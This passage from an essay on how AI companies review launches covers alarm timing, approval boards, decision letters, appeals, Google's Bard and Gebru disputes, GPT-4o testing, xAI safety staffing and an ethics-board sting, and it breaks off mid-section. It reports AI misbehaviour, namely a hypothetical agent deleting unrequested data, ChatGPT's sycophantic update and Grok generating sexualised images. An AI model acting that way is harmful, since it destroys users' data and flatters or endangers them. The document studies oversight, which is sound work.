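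Timing also affects whether engineers act on findings. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes a tool called Infer, which at first ran overnight and produced a list of bugs. Its developers assigned 20 to 30 of them to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them, but almost nobody did, although the team thought fewer than one in five were false alarms. When Infer began to comment during code review instead, programmers fixed over 70% of what it reported. They said they already had the code in mind and the warning concerned a change they had just made.

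The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of timing, because the two sets of bugs were different. The overnight list came from code already in use, where testing and earlier reviews would have removed many of the serious problems. At Google, programmers thought 74% of the issues a compiler caught were real problems, compared with 21% of those in code they had already checked in. Still, a rise from almost nothing to 70% is large, and the programmers attributed it to when and where they saw the warnings. A reviewer who notices a flaw in an agent's permissions should therefore tell the team while the permissions are still being designed, in whatever tool the team uses to discuss them. The team may not respond to the same finding if it arrives three weeks later as item 27 in a report.

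### When false alarms are worth it

AI safety reviewers can't always keep false alarms below 10%. Suppose investigating a warning takes $300 of an engineer's time, and one warning in 50 reveals a flaw that would do $1 million of damage. Each investigation prevents $20,000 of damage on average, so the engineer should investigate them all, even though 98% are false alarms. But there is a better than even chance that the first 30 will all be false alarms, and by then the engineer may have stopped reading the warnings properly.

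Facebook dealt with this problem by having security specialists handle the less certain warnings. It tolerates more false alarms from its security tool, Zoncolan, than from Infer because a missed security flaw can do more damage. Only the types of warning that are nearly always right go straight to programmers. Less certain ones go to an on-call security engineer, who can block the change and help rewrite it, and the least certain go on a list for security staff to search. Zoncolan found 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs, more than either manual reviews or outsiders reporting bugs for rewards, and staff acted on about 80% of its reports.

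An AI company could do the same with its automated tests. Suppose the tests raise 100 alarms a month, five of them real. If a specialist spends half an hour on each and correctly discards 90, engineers will receive ten, half of them real. This takes 50 hours of the specialist's time and saves engineers from investigating 90 false alarms. But if the specialist discards a real alarm, no engineer will see it, so a second person should recheck some of the discards.

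### Does approval by outsiders prevent failures?

Some software researchers argue that companies should largely do away with approval by people outside the team. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), from a Google Cloud research programme on how organisations build and release software, is the usual evidence. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be "low performers" at delivering software if an outside board or a senior manager had to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that such approval went with fewer failed changes. It did find that adding approvals went with larger and less frequent releases, which failed more often. (One sentence in the report, taken literally, describes earlier research as finding that heavy approval went with fewer failures. The next paragraph cites the same research for the opposite point, so this is probably a slip.)

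The results are self-reported. DORA's *Survey Questions* include whether a senior manager must approve all significant changes and whether the respondent feels confident of getting changes through in good time. Someone frustrated with the approval process may also describe everything else more negatively. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since, as DORA points out, organisations often add approvals after a bad release.

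The figures are also getting old. RedMonk, a firm of software industry analysts, reports that DORA stopped sorting respondents into low and elite performers in 2025, so no newer figure is directly comparable to the 2.6. That year, 95% of respondents relied on AI at work, according to DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), and heavier use of AI was associated with less stable releases (quoted in RedMonk, 2025). It isn't clear that light approval works as well for code that AI wrote.

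A more basic reason to doubt that the finding applies to rare, severe harms is that a failure rate counts every failure equally, however severe. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a year and 500 of them fail. If a review board stops one change that would have exposed every customer's medical records, the failure rate falls from 5% to 4.99%. No survey could detect that difference, although the board may have saved the company. DORA's preferred alternative, finding and correcting errors quickly, also works much better for a broken web page than for a model whose weights anyone can download.

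British banks and insurers provide some evidence on severe failures. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates them, found that technology changes caused 7.4% of the incidents that affected customers in 2019 but 24% of the most severe ones, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. The firms' change advisory boards had approved over 90% of the major changes in the review, and at some firms the board had never rejected one (HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021)). The regulator wondered whether these boards worked more like air traffic controllers than inspectors. The boards may have been rubber-stamping changes, or teams may have prepared more carefully because they knew a board would look. The FCA also found that firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes,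 which is also only a correlation but points in the opposite direction from DORA's.

Even DORA recommends a form of triage. Its *Streamlining change approval* advises having teammates approve most changes, with automated tests as a backstop, and suggests flagging high-risk changes for extra scrutiny. For a company that will keep its reviewers, a more useful finding is that respondents who knew the steps of the approval process and were confident of getting through them were 1.8 times more likely to be among the best performers.

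### What a usable decision contains

Engineers can act on a decision if it tells them what could go wrong, how the reviewers know, which rule applies, what would change the answer, and by when. Suppose a team has built an agent that maintains customers' databases and wants to let it run unattended. Here is an invented refusal that does none of this:

> The committee has reviewed this feature and has significant concerns about its level of autonomy. We cannot approve it at this time. Please strengthen the safeguards and resubmit.

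The team could spend a month adding a login screen and get the same letter again. This version gives it something to work with:

> You can't release the database agent to run unattended yet, but you can release it today if customers have to confirm each deletion. In six of 400 test runs on copies of real databases, the agent deleted data that nobody had asked it to delete, mostly when the request contained a vague word such as "tidy". I have attached the logs of all six. We didn't test databases larger than one terabyte. Rule 4 lets an agent take irreversible actions without approval only if its error rate is below 0.5%. We considered whether nightly backups make the deletions reversible, but a customer could still lose a day's work. We will approve unattended use if you keep deleted data recoverable for 30 days, or if the agent completes 600 new test runs, which we will supply, without an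 unrequested deletion. We will answer within three working days of you sending us the results. I made this decision, and you have until 14 March to tell me if you think I have misread the logs or the rule. If we still disagree, a panel that has not worked on the case will review it.

The second letter took longer to write, perhaps an hour, but the team can check almost everything in it. An engineer might open the logs and find that the customer had asked for the deletion in two of the six runs. That would lower the error rate from 1.5% to 1%, which is still too high, so the dispute would be settled. The team also knows it can release a restricted version immediately. The reviewers chose 600 runs because if an agent makes no errors in that many, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.5%.

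A team that is told exactly how to pass may fix only what the reviewers will test. It could train the agent never to delete anything when it sees the word "tidy" and leave the underlying problem alone. So the reviewers supply new test runs instead of reusing the old ones. They should also state the hazard in general terms, so that a team that has only hidden the symptom can't claim to have met the condition.

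Reviewers can't always share the evidence behind a finding. If a model gave accurate instructions for making a pathogen more infectious, the logs themselves are dangerous. The reviewers could show the logs to one or two members of the team with the right clearance, and tell everyone else what the hazard is, which rule applies and what would change the decision.

Approvals with conditions need the same care, and reviewers should separate requirements from suggestions. Google does something similar by letting only its most reliable checks stop a build. If an ethics board sends a researcher 14 comments without saying which ones matter, the researcher has to treat them all as compulsory. This may be why so many researchers think of review as fuss over wording.

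### Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru

In 2020, Google rejected a research paper by Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, without giving her the reasons in writing. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which she wrote with colleagues and outside academics, surveyed known problems with large language models, such as the energy needed to train them and the biases they learn from web text. Google was reviewing a publication rather than a model, but the dispute was largely about how reviewers should treat the people whose work they review.

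Simonite (2021) draws on interviews and documents in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. In late November, an executive named Megan Kacholia gave Gebru about a week to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of several of her team members. Kacholia sent Gebru's manager a document listing the paper's flaws, but told him to read it to her and not to pass it on. According to Gebru's memory and notes, the document suggested no specific changes. Its objections were that the paper dealt with some topics "casually" and was too bleak about the technology.

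Gebru sent back six pages of responses and asked how she could revise the paper. In an email published in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, she wrote that the company ignored her responses and repeated the order to retract. She wasn't supposed to know who had written the feedback. She then offered to remove her name from the paper if Google would tell her who had reviewed it and how, and would set up a more transparent process. If not, she said, she would leave once her team could manage without her. Google refused and ended her employment at once, also citing an email in which she had criticised its diversity programmes. Google maintains that she resigned, but she says she was fired.

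Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave a different account to staff, which Platformer also published. He wrote that the team had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, although the company required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers from several departments then decided that it fell short of Google's standard and ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. Dean said the authors had received this feedback, and he objected to Gebru's demand for the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted.

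Colleagues disputed much of this. In a letter quoted in VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020), they said that a subject expert and Gebru's manager had approved the paper and that leaders had given no written feedback. According to Vice's *Google’s firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*, they also cited internal data on the two-week rule, which showed that most approvals came just before a deadline and 41% came after it. If those figures are right, Google held Gebru to a rule it rarely enforced. Within days, about 1,600 Google employees had signed a public protest letter.

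Both accounts could be partly true. The paper may well have left out relevant research, but authors normally fix missing citations by adding them, and the conference accepted the paper. If Google had sent Gebru a list of the missing studies and a date for a revised draft, everyone could have seen whether the citations were the real objection. Because it didn't, many people concluded that the company wanted to suppress criticism of a profitable technology. Google told Simonite that managers had held back partly because they feared Gebru would spread their feedback around the company. The emails ended up in the press anyway. Google could reasonably have kept the reviewers' names private, but it should have shared their reasons.

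The review was only one cause of Gebru's break with Google. She had clashed with managers for two years over the treatment of women and Black employees, and some colleagues thought she was too confrontational. A better letter might not have kept her at the company.

The rules for papers had also been changing. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report, describes an extra round of review for papers on dozens of subjects, including China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services. Employees thought it had begun that June. In February 2021, research executives told staff that they were trying to regain trust, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). They were testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks, and most papers would need no extra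 vetting. Google also moved the Ethical AI team from Kacholia to another executive, Marian Croak, according to *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021). These changes may have spared many authors a review, but an author whose paper did need one might still have had to guess at the reasons.

### Reviews that people accepted

Researchers who go through Stanford University's review of AI research seem to like it. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist there, and colleagues described the review in *Ethics and society review* (2021). Applicants to a large AI grant programme must first write a short statement of the harm their project could do to society and how they would reduce it. A panel of professors from several fields reads the statement, suggests risks or remedies the applicants missed, and keeps discussing the plan with them until it is good enough. The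 university releases the money only after that. The panel's most common concerns included harm to minority groups and the possible misuse of results.

After the first year of Stanford's panel, every researcher who answered a survey was willing to submit future projects to it, and 58% thought it had influenced the design of their research. Only about two dozen people answered, so the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 77%. Respondents had also just received grants that depended on the panel, and some of the people who ran the review asked the questions. Even so, few ethics boards could expect unanimous support in a survey of their applicants. The panel starts from the researchers' own account of the risks and helps them improve it, so they have less reason to feel accused. It also reviews projects before anyone has spent a year on them, when the plan is easy to change.

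Companies have similar bodies, often with more power. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data in companies, government, universities and charities. Eight, including everyone from health companies and the finance industry, had a board that reviewed algorithms. Five of these boards could stop a project, and the other three could only advise. Of the people without a board, seven thought having one would be promising, and only one person, from a small organisation, did not.

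The boards differed in speed and format. One person in finance said that low-risk models got approval almost instantly and complex ones in two weeks to a month. In one health organisation, full approval could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. Checkpoints let a board suggest improvements while developers can still make them, much as Infer did, but when there are several, a developer may find it hard to tell whether they are helping or just causing delay. Another organisation had required every developer to present to the board in person, then switched to written reviews because the meetings were too burdensome. So the face-to-face decisions that worked for selected studies in Milwaukee may not suit routine cases.

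Ten people thought a review was more likely to succeed if it fitted into the organisation's existing procedures, and six mentioned the support of senior leaders. Banks already had staff who checked financial models, so checking an AI model was not new to them. A technology company without that tradition can attach safety review to something engineers already do, such as code review or a launch checklist.

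Thirteen of the 17 interviewees described tension between responsible AI and profit, and seven mentioned the perception that governance is needless bureaucracy. Hadley and colleagues chose people who were likely to take part in such work and found some of them at a conference on fairness in AI, so the interviews probably make review boards look more popular than they are.

### Ways to appeal

An engineer who has read the reasons and still thinks the reviewers are wrong needs a way to appeal. The quickest appeal is to the same reviewers. This works well for mistakes of fact. For example, when Koocher's team pointed a doubtful ethics board to earlier research, the board let the study go ahead. But it works badly when the reviewers have put their position in writing and would be embarrassed to change it.

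American researchers can usually appeal only to the board that rejected their study. The man who submitted contrived data did so after losing two appeals, and Petersen's study of doctors' bonuses lost a site. These cases show that the lack of an outside appeal does harm, but not how much.

Boards defend the arrangement by arguing that university officials want the grant money, so an appeal to them would give the decision to the people with the strongest motive to approve. An outside panel might also know less about the local patients and researchers, and every appeal takes time. The officials' conflict of interest is a good reason not to send appeals to them, but it isn't a reason to rule out appeals to another ethics board. Canada's national policy on research ethics requires institutions to provide an appeal once a researcher and a board have failed to agree, and applicants to Britain's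 National Health Service can ask for a second committee to review a rejected application. Outside appeals are therefore practical, at least where a national system exists to organise them.

A second panel may disagree with the first even when neither has made a mistake. In the British trial of newborn babies, an appeal against one of the three committees that objected to opt-out consent would probably have succeeded, but only because most of the other committees held a different view. If engineers learn that a second panel often reaches a different decision, they will appeal every refusal.

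Such appeals can do more harm than good even if the second panel is fairly accurate. Suppose reviewers have blocked 100 projects, of which five would have caused harm. As in the earlier examples, a harm counts as a loss of 100 and blocking a safe project as a loss of 1. If every team appeals and the panel decides each case afresh and is right 80% of the time, it will release 76 safe projects and one dangerous one. That avoids a loss of 76 but causes a loss of 100. At 90% accuracy, it would release about 86 safe projects and, on average, half a dangerous one, avoiding a loss of 86 and causing a loss of 50. Appeals break even at about 84% accuracy. Teams with weak cases may not bother to appeal, which would help, but a company can't count on that.

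The panel will probably be more accurate if it starts from the first reviewers' evidence and checks only whether they got a fact wrong, misread the rule or overlooked something important. If they didn't, it should let the decision stand. The database team could win its appeal by showing that the customers had asked for the deletions, but not just because three other people are less concerned about deletions.

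The third possibility is an appeal to an executive, who can decide quickly and weigh the loss to the company. Four of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed worked in organisations where one person could approve algorithms. Interviewees liked the speed and the clear responsibility, but they worried that one person might know too little, have too much to do or have a conflict of interest. An executive who is also responsible for the launch has an obvious conflict. It therefore makes sense for executives to hear appeals about how much risk the company should accept, and for a panel of specialists to hear appeals about what the tests found.

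A company could give the original reviewers two days to correct factual mistakes and a second panel a week to resolve any remaining objections. The block would stay in force during the appeal, as would any limited release the reviewers had allowed. If the panel hears 20 cases a year and each takes three people four hours, the total is 240 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time.

Appeals from blocked teams, like the researchers' complaints at Ohio State, can only push review towards leniency. Outvoted reviewers and engineers elsewhere in the company should be able to challenge an approval on the same terms as blocked teams. Someone who had seen the database agent wipe a two-terabyte system, a size the reviewers never tested, could then ask the panel to reconsider its approval before the agent ran unattended.

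## Keeping the power to say no under commercial pressure

Good reasons and fair appeals achieve little if executives stop listening to reviewers as soon as a competitor launches a product. Google refused for years to release a chatbot, but less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, it opened one to the public against its reviewers' advice.

### How Google changed its mind about chatbots

Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, started a chatbot called Meena as a side project. After Google described it in a 2020 research paper, his team asked to release it, even if only in the limited way OpenAI had released GPT-2, an early language model. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, former product manager Gaurav Nemade said leaders refused because Meena didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. De Freitas and Noam Shazeer,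 who had helped develop the type of model behind ChatGPT, improved the chatbot and renamed it LaMDA. They tried to get it into Google Assistant and later asked for a public demonstration, but executives turned them down. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asked them to stay but didn't promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded a chatbot company.

Google had commercial reasons for caution too. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler, and Google's executives feared for the company's reputation and for the search advertising that brought in most of its revenue. A spokesman said a research prototype was a long way from a product people could safely use every day. Nick Fox, a Google executive responsible for search, later thought the company's brand had required it to let a competitor go first, according to Semafor's *Google's Nick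 Fox on remaking its search engine*.

The caution annoyed engineers well beyond the chatbot team. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report based on interviews with 18 current and former workers, describes engineers' difficulty getting access to Google's most advanced models. Some began projects by experimenting with other companies' models instead. People in product teams looking for a reason Google was slow tended to point to its public commitment to ethics.

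In November 2022, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google, said in an interview that it wouldn't be responsible "at this stage" for the company to let people mass-produce AI content without controls. Fortune (2023) pointed out that OpenAI released ChatGPT four weeks later.

By December, Google's leaders had declared a "code red", employees told Bloomberg. (Pichai later denied having declared one, according to Briefly's *Google is now the best at AI*.) A New York Times article from January 2023, republished by Khaleej Times, describes plans from an internal slide presentation. A fast track called the "Green Lane" pushed the staff who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve new AI more quickly. Google would also find ways for development teams to conduct their own reviews, and would "recalibrate" how much risk it took. It still wanted its chatbot search to be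 safe and get facts right, but for other products it would try to curb rather than prevent problems such as hateful content and misinformation.

A company can review a project quickly without rubber-stamping it, for example by giving the project its own lawyers. Victor reports in *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that legal reviews of new features for Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, could start and finish in a day. But Google staff responsible for safety and ethics told Bloomberg that they had also been ordered not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them.

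Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, called a meeting that December and suggested that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored its products' readiness in several categories. She said products would still need 100% on child safety, but 80% or 85% on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might be enough for a launch.

An employee testing Bard found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February, another called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 colleagues saw. In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard could cause harm and wasn't ready. According to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled them, and Google soon opened Bard to the public as an "experiment".

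Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the result to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with better safeguards and disclaimers. An anonymous former employee, quoted in Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, alleged that Gennai had edited the reviewers' responses before passing them on. Google called this one person's inaccurate view of how it launches products. All the accounts are consistent with the reviewers having advised against a launch that went ahead, but they differ on who made the decision and what that person had read.

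Digital Watch reports that in January 2024, Gennai left her post and Google moved about 90% of her team into its trust and safety organisation. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a summary of a Wired report, says that a spokesperson promised the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. The former employee told Fox Business that after the move, risk assessments focused less on harm to users and more on risk to the business.

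### Did over-caution or competition defeat the reviewers?

Google's reviewers may have lost support because of over-caution. Leaders had rejected even a limited release of the chatbot Meena, which might have shown how people would use it while putting few of them at risk. Two leading engineers left, and their colleagues blamed the company's ethical commitments for its slowness. The review process may also have been poor. The former employee told Fox Business that reviewers usually had no deadline, that many lacked a technical background, and that product teams could refuse to run the tests reviewers asked for. If so, executives had little reason to expect a reliable answer within a week.

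The timing points more towards competition. De Freitas and his colleagues had been frustrated since 2020 and nothing had changed, but Google loosened its rules within weeks of ChatGPT's release. According to Fortune (2023), the US Justice Department argued in its antitrust case that Google hesitated until Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and its plans for Bing became public, and then declared a code red. The department had an interest in this version because it was trying to show that competition changes Google's behaviour. OpenAI also rushed safety testing in 2024, when its testing rules were too new for over-caution to have turned many people against them.

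Google's reviewers may also have had less power before 2022 than it seemed. Their advice to keep chatbots private suited the company's commercial interests, because it protected Google's reputation and advertising. A review team can tell how much power it has only when it recommends something expensive that executives don't already want to do.

But companies sometimes slow down for safety despite competition. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026 because of the hacking risk, and that Anthropic said it had stopped testing its own AI on cybersecurity problems after disclosing breaches. Both decisions followed embarrassing security incidents, so executives may accept such delays more easily after seeing something go wrong. Even during Google's code red, Gennai didn't propose lowering the standard for child safety.

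Competition therefore looks like the main reason for Google's reversal, and years of refusals had probably left the reviewers with fewer allies by then. A single case can't show how much each contributed. A review team can't control its company's competitors, but it can offer limited releases and answer quickly, which gives executives less reason to go around it.

Executives can have a good reason to accept more risk when a rival gets ahead. In the formula used earlier, if the loss from a false block (D) rises from 1 to 10 while the harm (H) stays at 100, the threshold for blocking rises from about 1% to 9%. But the extra loss falls on the company. The public loses less from a delay at Google once people can use ChatGPT instead, so counting everyone's losses might give a lower threshold than before. The additional harm might be smaller too, if users could suffer the same harm from the rival's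 product. An executive who wants to "recalibrate" should say whose losses have changed.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI promised the White House in 2023 that it would rigorously test new models. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big opportunity to apply its new rules on catastrophic risk. According to a Washington Post investigation republished by the Sun Journal, some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a date the company's leaders had set. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and testers had to fit the evaluations into one week. "We basically failed at the process," one person said.

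A representative of the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, disagreed, saying a week had been enough to complete them, though the timing was "squeezed". The team had practised in advance, booked evaluators in several cities and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the results. An OpenAI spokesperson denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and the company promised to allow more time in future.

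The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) gives the model's risk scores, but OpenAI didn't publish it until 8 August, about three months after the launch. Until then, outsiders had little to check. Evidence from The Washington Post's sources shows that reviewers had too little time to be confident, but the sources didn't say that the tests had missed anything dangerous, and many employees had expected the model to pass.

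The representative had also agreed on a fallback plan with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and other leaders in April. If the tests found something alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. OpenAI would therefore lose much less by saying no. Suppose it would have lost 50 units by cancelling the launch and 5 by switching to the older version. With a possible harm of 100, the threshold for blocking the new version falls from 33% to about 5%. Reviewers who expect pressure over a launch date should ask for a fallback before anyone announces the date.

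### The update that felt slightly off

A year later, OpenAI released an update to the same model despite some of its testers' doubts. The update, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

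OpenAI's update combined several changes that each looked useful, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these probably weakened the part of the training that had kept sycophancy in check. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user response and released the update, which it now describes as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, two days after the update reached all users, it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI began to restore the old version the next day.

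The company had treated some risks as reasons to stop a launch and others as things to monitor. Its blocking tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, while it used tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress. After the release, it made several changes:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can formally block a launch, even when the evidence is only a tester's judgement and the numbers look good.
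- Someone must explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch.
- The release process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI will announce small updates as well as large ones, with their known limitations.

OpenAI's account is unusually frank, but it doesn't show how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be harmless. If they feel uneasy about half of all harmless updates, letting unease alone block a launch would stop many of them unnecessarily. A sensible compromise would be to delay the launch for a few days when testers object, while someone works out what is bothering them and writes a test for it. The testers could have helped by giving examples of the conversations that worried them.

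Better review might not have caught everything, because OpenAI's staff gave different explanations for the model's sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* cites a model designer, who blamed the model's standing instructions at launch, and the head of model behaviour, who said the company had used people's feedback with too little nuance.

### Safety staff at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had very few reviewers to overrule. For most of 2025, its team for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three people, while rivals had dozens, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. Safety teams at X, Musk's social network, repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let people make illegal sexual images. They also struggled to work out which xAI team to contact. In early December, three senior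 employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving.

That month, xAI built its image-editing tools into X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's Grok chatbot produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the new year, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Meanwhile, Grok's average daily downloads rose by 72% from December to January. Musk said he wasn't aware of any naked images of minors, and xAI later began to recruit more safety staff.

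Former employees disagree about who was responsible. One told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. But Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on Grok, says in a lawsuit filed in June 2026 that Musk told the company to follow the law and test its models properly. Kim instead blames his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, who allegedly ignored these instructions and said he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed badly (Bellan, *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety*, 2026). Kim says xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present his safety findings to its leaders, as Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) also reports. No court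 has ruled on these claims, and xAI did not immediately respond to them.

Ba led both research and safety before he left in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That week, Musk told staff that what mattered was "velocity and acceleration" (Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, 2026). He answered criticism of the company's safety work by saying safety was everyone's job, according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). That is a good attitude for engineers, but it leaves unclear who can stop a launch.

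### The ethics board that approved a fake device

Ethics boards have far more formal power than any of these teams, but they can still fail to use it. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes an undercover test of the ethics review system that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, began in 2008. Investigators invented a device to help women heal after surgery, and a company whose only premises were a mailbox. The device matched several official examples of products with significant risk. The investigators forged a researcher's CV and medical licence, wrote a deliberately vague protocol, and sent it to three commercial boards, chosen partly because they required little paperwork.

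Two of the boards asked for so much more information that the investigators gave up. One wanted the results of animal tests mentioned in the protocol, which didn't exist. A member of the other later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board, Coast IRB, believed a false statement that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the device, although a quick search of the agency's database would have found no record of it. Coast asked the company to rewrite its consent form at a fifth-grade reading level, then approved the study unanimously, describing the plan in its minutes as "probably very safe".

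Coast therefore fussed over the wording of a consent form, which is what researchers most often complain about, but approved the study without real scrutiny. A board that asks for many changes can look strict without having checked whether the product is dangerous.

The GAO also invented a board and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a request to add a clinic to a trial that involved invasive surgery, and five others asked about its services. The Department of Health and Human Services registered the board without checking that it existed. The department had three people to handle about 600 registrations and applications a month, which would have left them less than an hour for each.

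After the investigation became public, federal officials found that Coast had broken several rules, and it closed. Coast called the investigation illegal and unnecessary. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* quotes the head of another commercial board, who thought the result showed "one bad apple" in a system that worked. Marjorie Speers, whose organisation accredits research-protection programmes, thought some university boards would have approved the study too. Results from three boards chosen for their light paperwork can't show who is right, but none of the three noticed that the medical licence was forged.

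### Letting researchers choose their board

The Institute for Progress proposes letting researchers with federal funding choose any qualified board for ethics review. Universities could neither refuse nor repeat that review. Researchers would pay for it from their own grants, so they could compare boards on price as well as speed. The share of experimental drug research reviewed by commercial boards had already risen from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021.

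The Institute argues that an outside board may also be more independent. In 1999, Jesse Gelsinger died as a volunteer in a university gene therapy trial. The lead researcher had a large financial interest in a company that stood to profit from the trial, the university had waived parts of its conflict-of-interest policy, and its oversight bodies consisted largely of its own staff. A board that doesn't depend on a powerful professor's employer should find it easier to refuse that professor.

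But a board that competes for customers depends on them instead, and the GAO's fake board attracted a customer by promising speed. The Institute replies that careless boards risk failing a federal audit and losing their reputation. Coast did close, which supports this, but only after an elaborate undercover operation exposed it. By then, Coast had approved trials for major drug companies, and more than 70 research organisations had named it as their board in agreements with the government. The Institute would also let agencies limit the choice to accredited boards. That might have excluded Coast, since Speers's organisation hadn't accredited any of the three boards in the test.

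Enforcement is the weakest part of the proposal. The Institute opposes reforming university boards through more audits because it says the government lacks the capacity, yet it relies on spot checks to keep commercial boards honest. Checking the few boards that handle most trials would be easier than checking thousands of universities, but it would still take more inspectors than the department had in 2009.

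Letting teams choose their reviewers would cause similar trouble inside an AI company. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of approving a dangerous project. If they judge independently, a team that can try them one after another has a 49% chance of getting an approval. Letting teams choose is reasonable for light reviews, where a mistake does little harm and reviewers may learn something when teams avoid them. For full reviews, someone outside the team should assign the reviewer, and any second reviewer should see the first one's refusal.

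### Who the reviewers answer to

Reviewers who report to the person responsible for a launch have a reason to approve it. At xAI, one person led both research and safety, and if Kim's account is right, that person fired an engineer for objecting. Gelsinger's death is further evidence of what can happen when reviewers and the person they review have the same employer. Both cases fit the argument for a separate reporting line, but neither proves it, because so much else was wrong in both.

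A separate reporting line isn't enough to protect reviewers' power to say no. Google's Responsible Innovation team sat in a compliance office, away from the product teams, and Bard still launched. According to the anonymous former employee, the separation weakened reviewers in one way, because the people who built AI and the people who tested it for fairness had different bosses and nobody made them work together. OpenAI's reorganisation of its Preparedness team brought reviewers closer to researchers, which may help with that problem but make them less independent.

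It matters more that whoever decides sees the reviewers' own words. If Google's senior leaders had received the Bard evaluation exactly as the team wrote it, with Gennai's additions marked, nobody could have argued later about whether she had softened it. The head of review should be able to disagree in a covering note, but not to edit the reviewers' findings.

### A veto or only advice

Under US rules, university officials can't approve a study that an ethics board has refused. This veto protects the board from its own institution, because an official who wants a grant has to persuade the board or give up. It doesn't protect against a board that approves too readily. Coast had the same veto as the two boards that rejected the fake device, but Coast approved it.

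In a company, a veto also lasts only as long as the executives let it. They can change the policy, replace the reviewer or decide that a product is an "experiment" that the rule doesn't cover. A veto would be harder to remove if only the board of directors could change it and the company had to announce any change.

The best argument for a veto is that advice is easy to dismiss when a launch is worth a lot. Suppose reviewers have blocked 20 projects, of which five would cause harm, with H at 100 and D at 1 as before. An executive who overrules four of these blocks at random would on average release three safe projects and one dangerous one, saving 3 and losing 100. For overruling to do more good than harm, the executive would have to pick projects with less than about a 1% chance of causing harm, when the average for the group is 25%. Some executives may know enough to do that, but being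 eager to launch doesn't make them better at identifying safe projects.

It seems sensible to give reviewers a veto over a short list of severe or irreversible harms that executives have agreed on before any particular launch, and to treat the rest of their findings as advice. A veto over everything would cause far too many false blocks, and executives would soon abolish it. Google and OpenAI's experience also suggests a narrower one. Google's child-safety threshold stayed at 100% while its fairness threshold fell, and OpenAI's deception tests, which couldn't block a launch, had less influence than the tests that could. However, neither company ran an experiment, and child safety is protected by law as well as by a company rule.

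### Signed overrides and internal audit

Where reviewers only advise, an executive who overrules them should do so in writing. For the database agent discussed earlier, the note might read:

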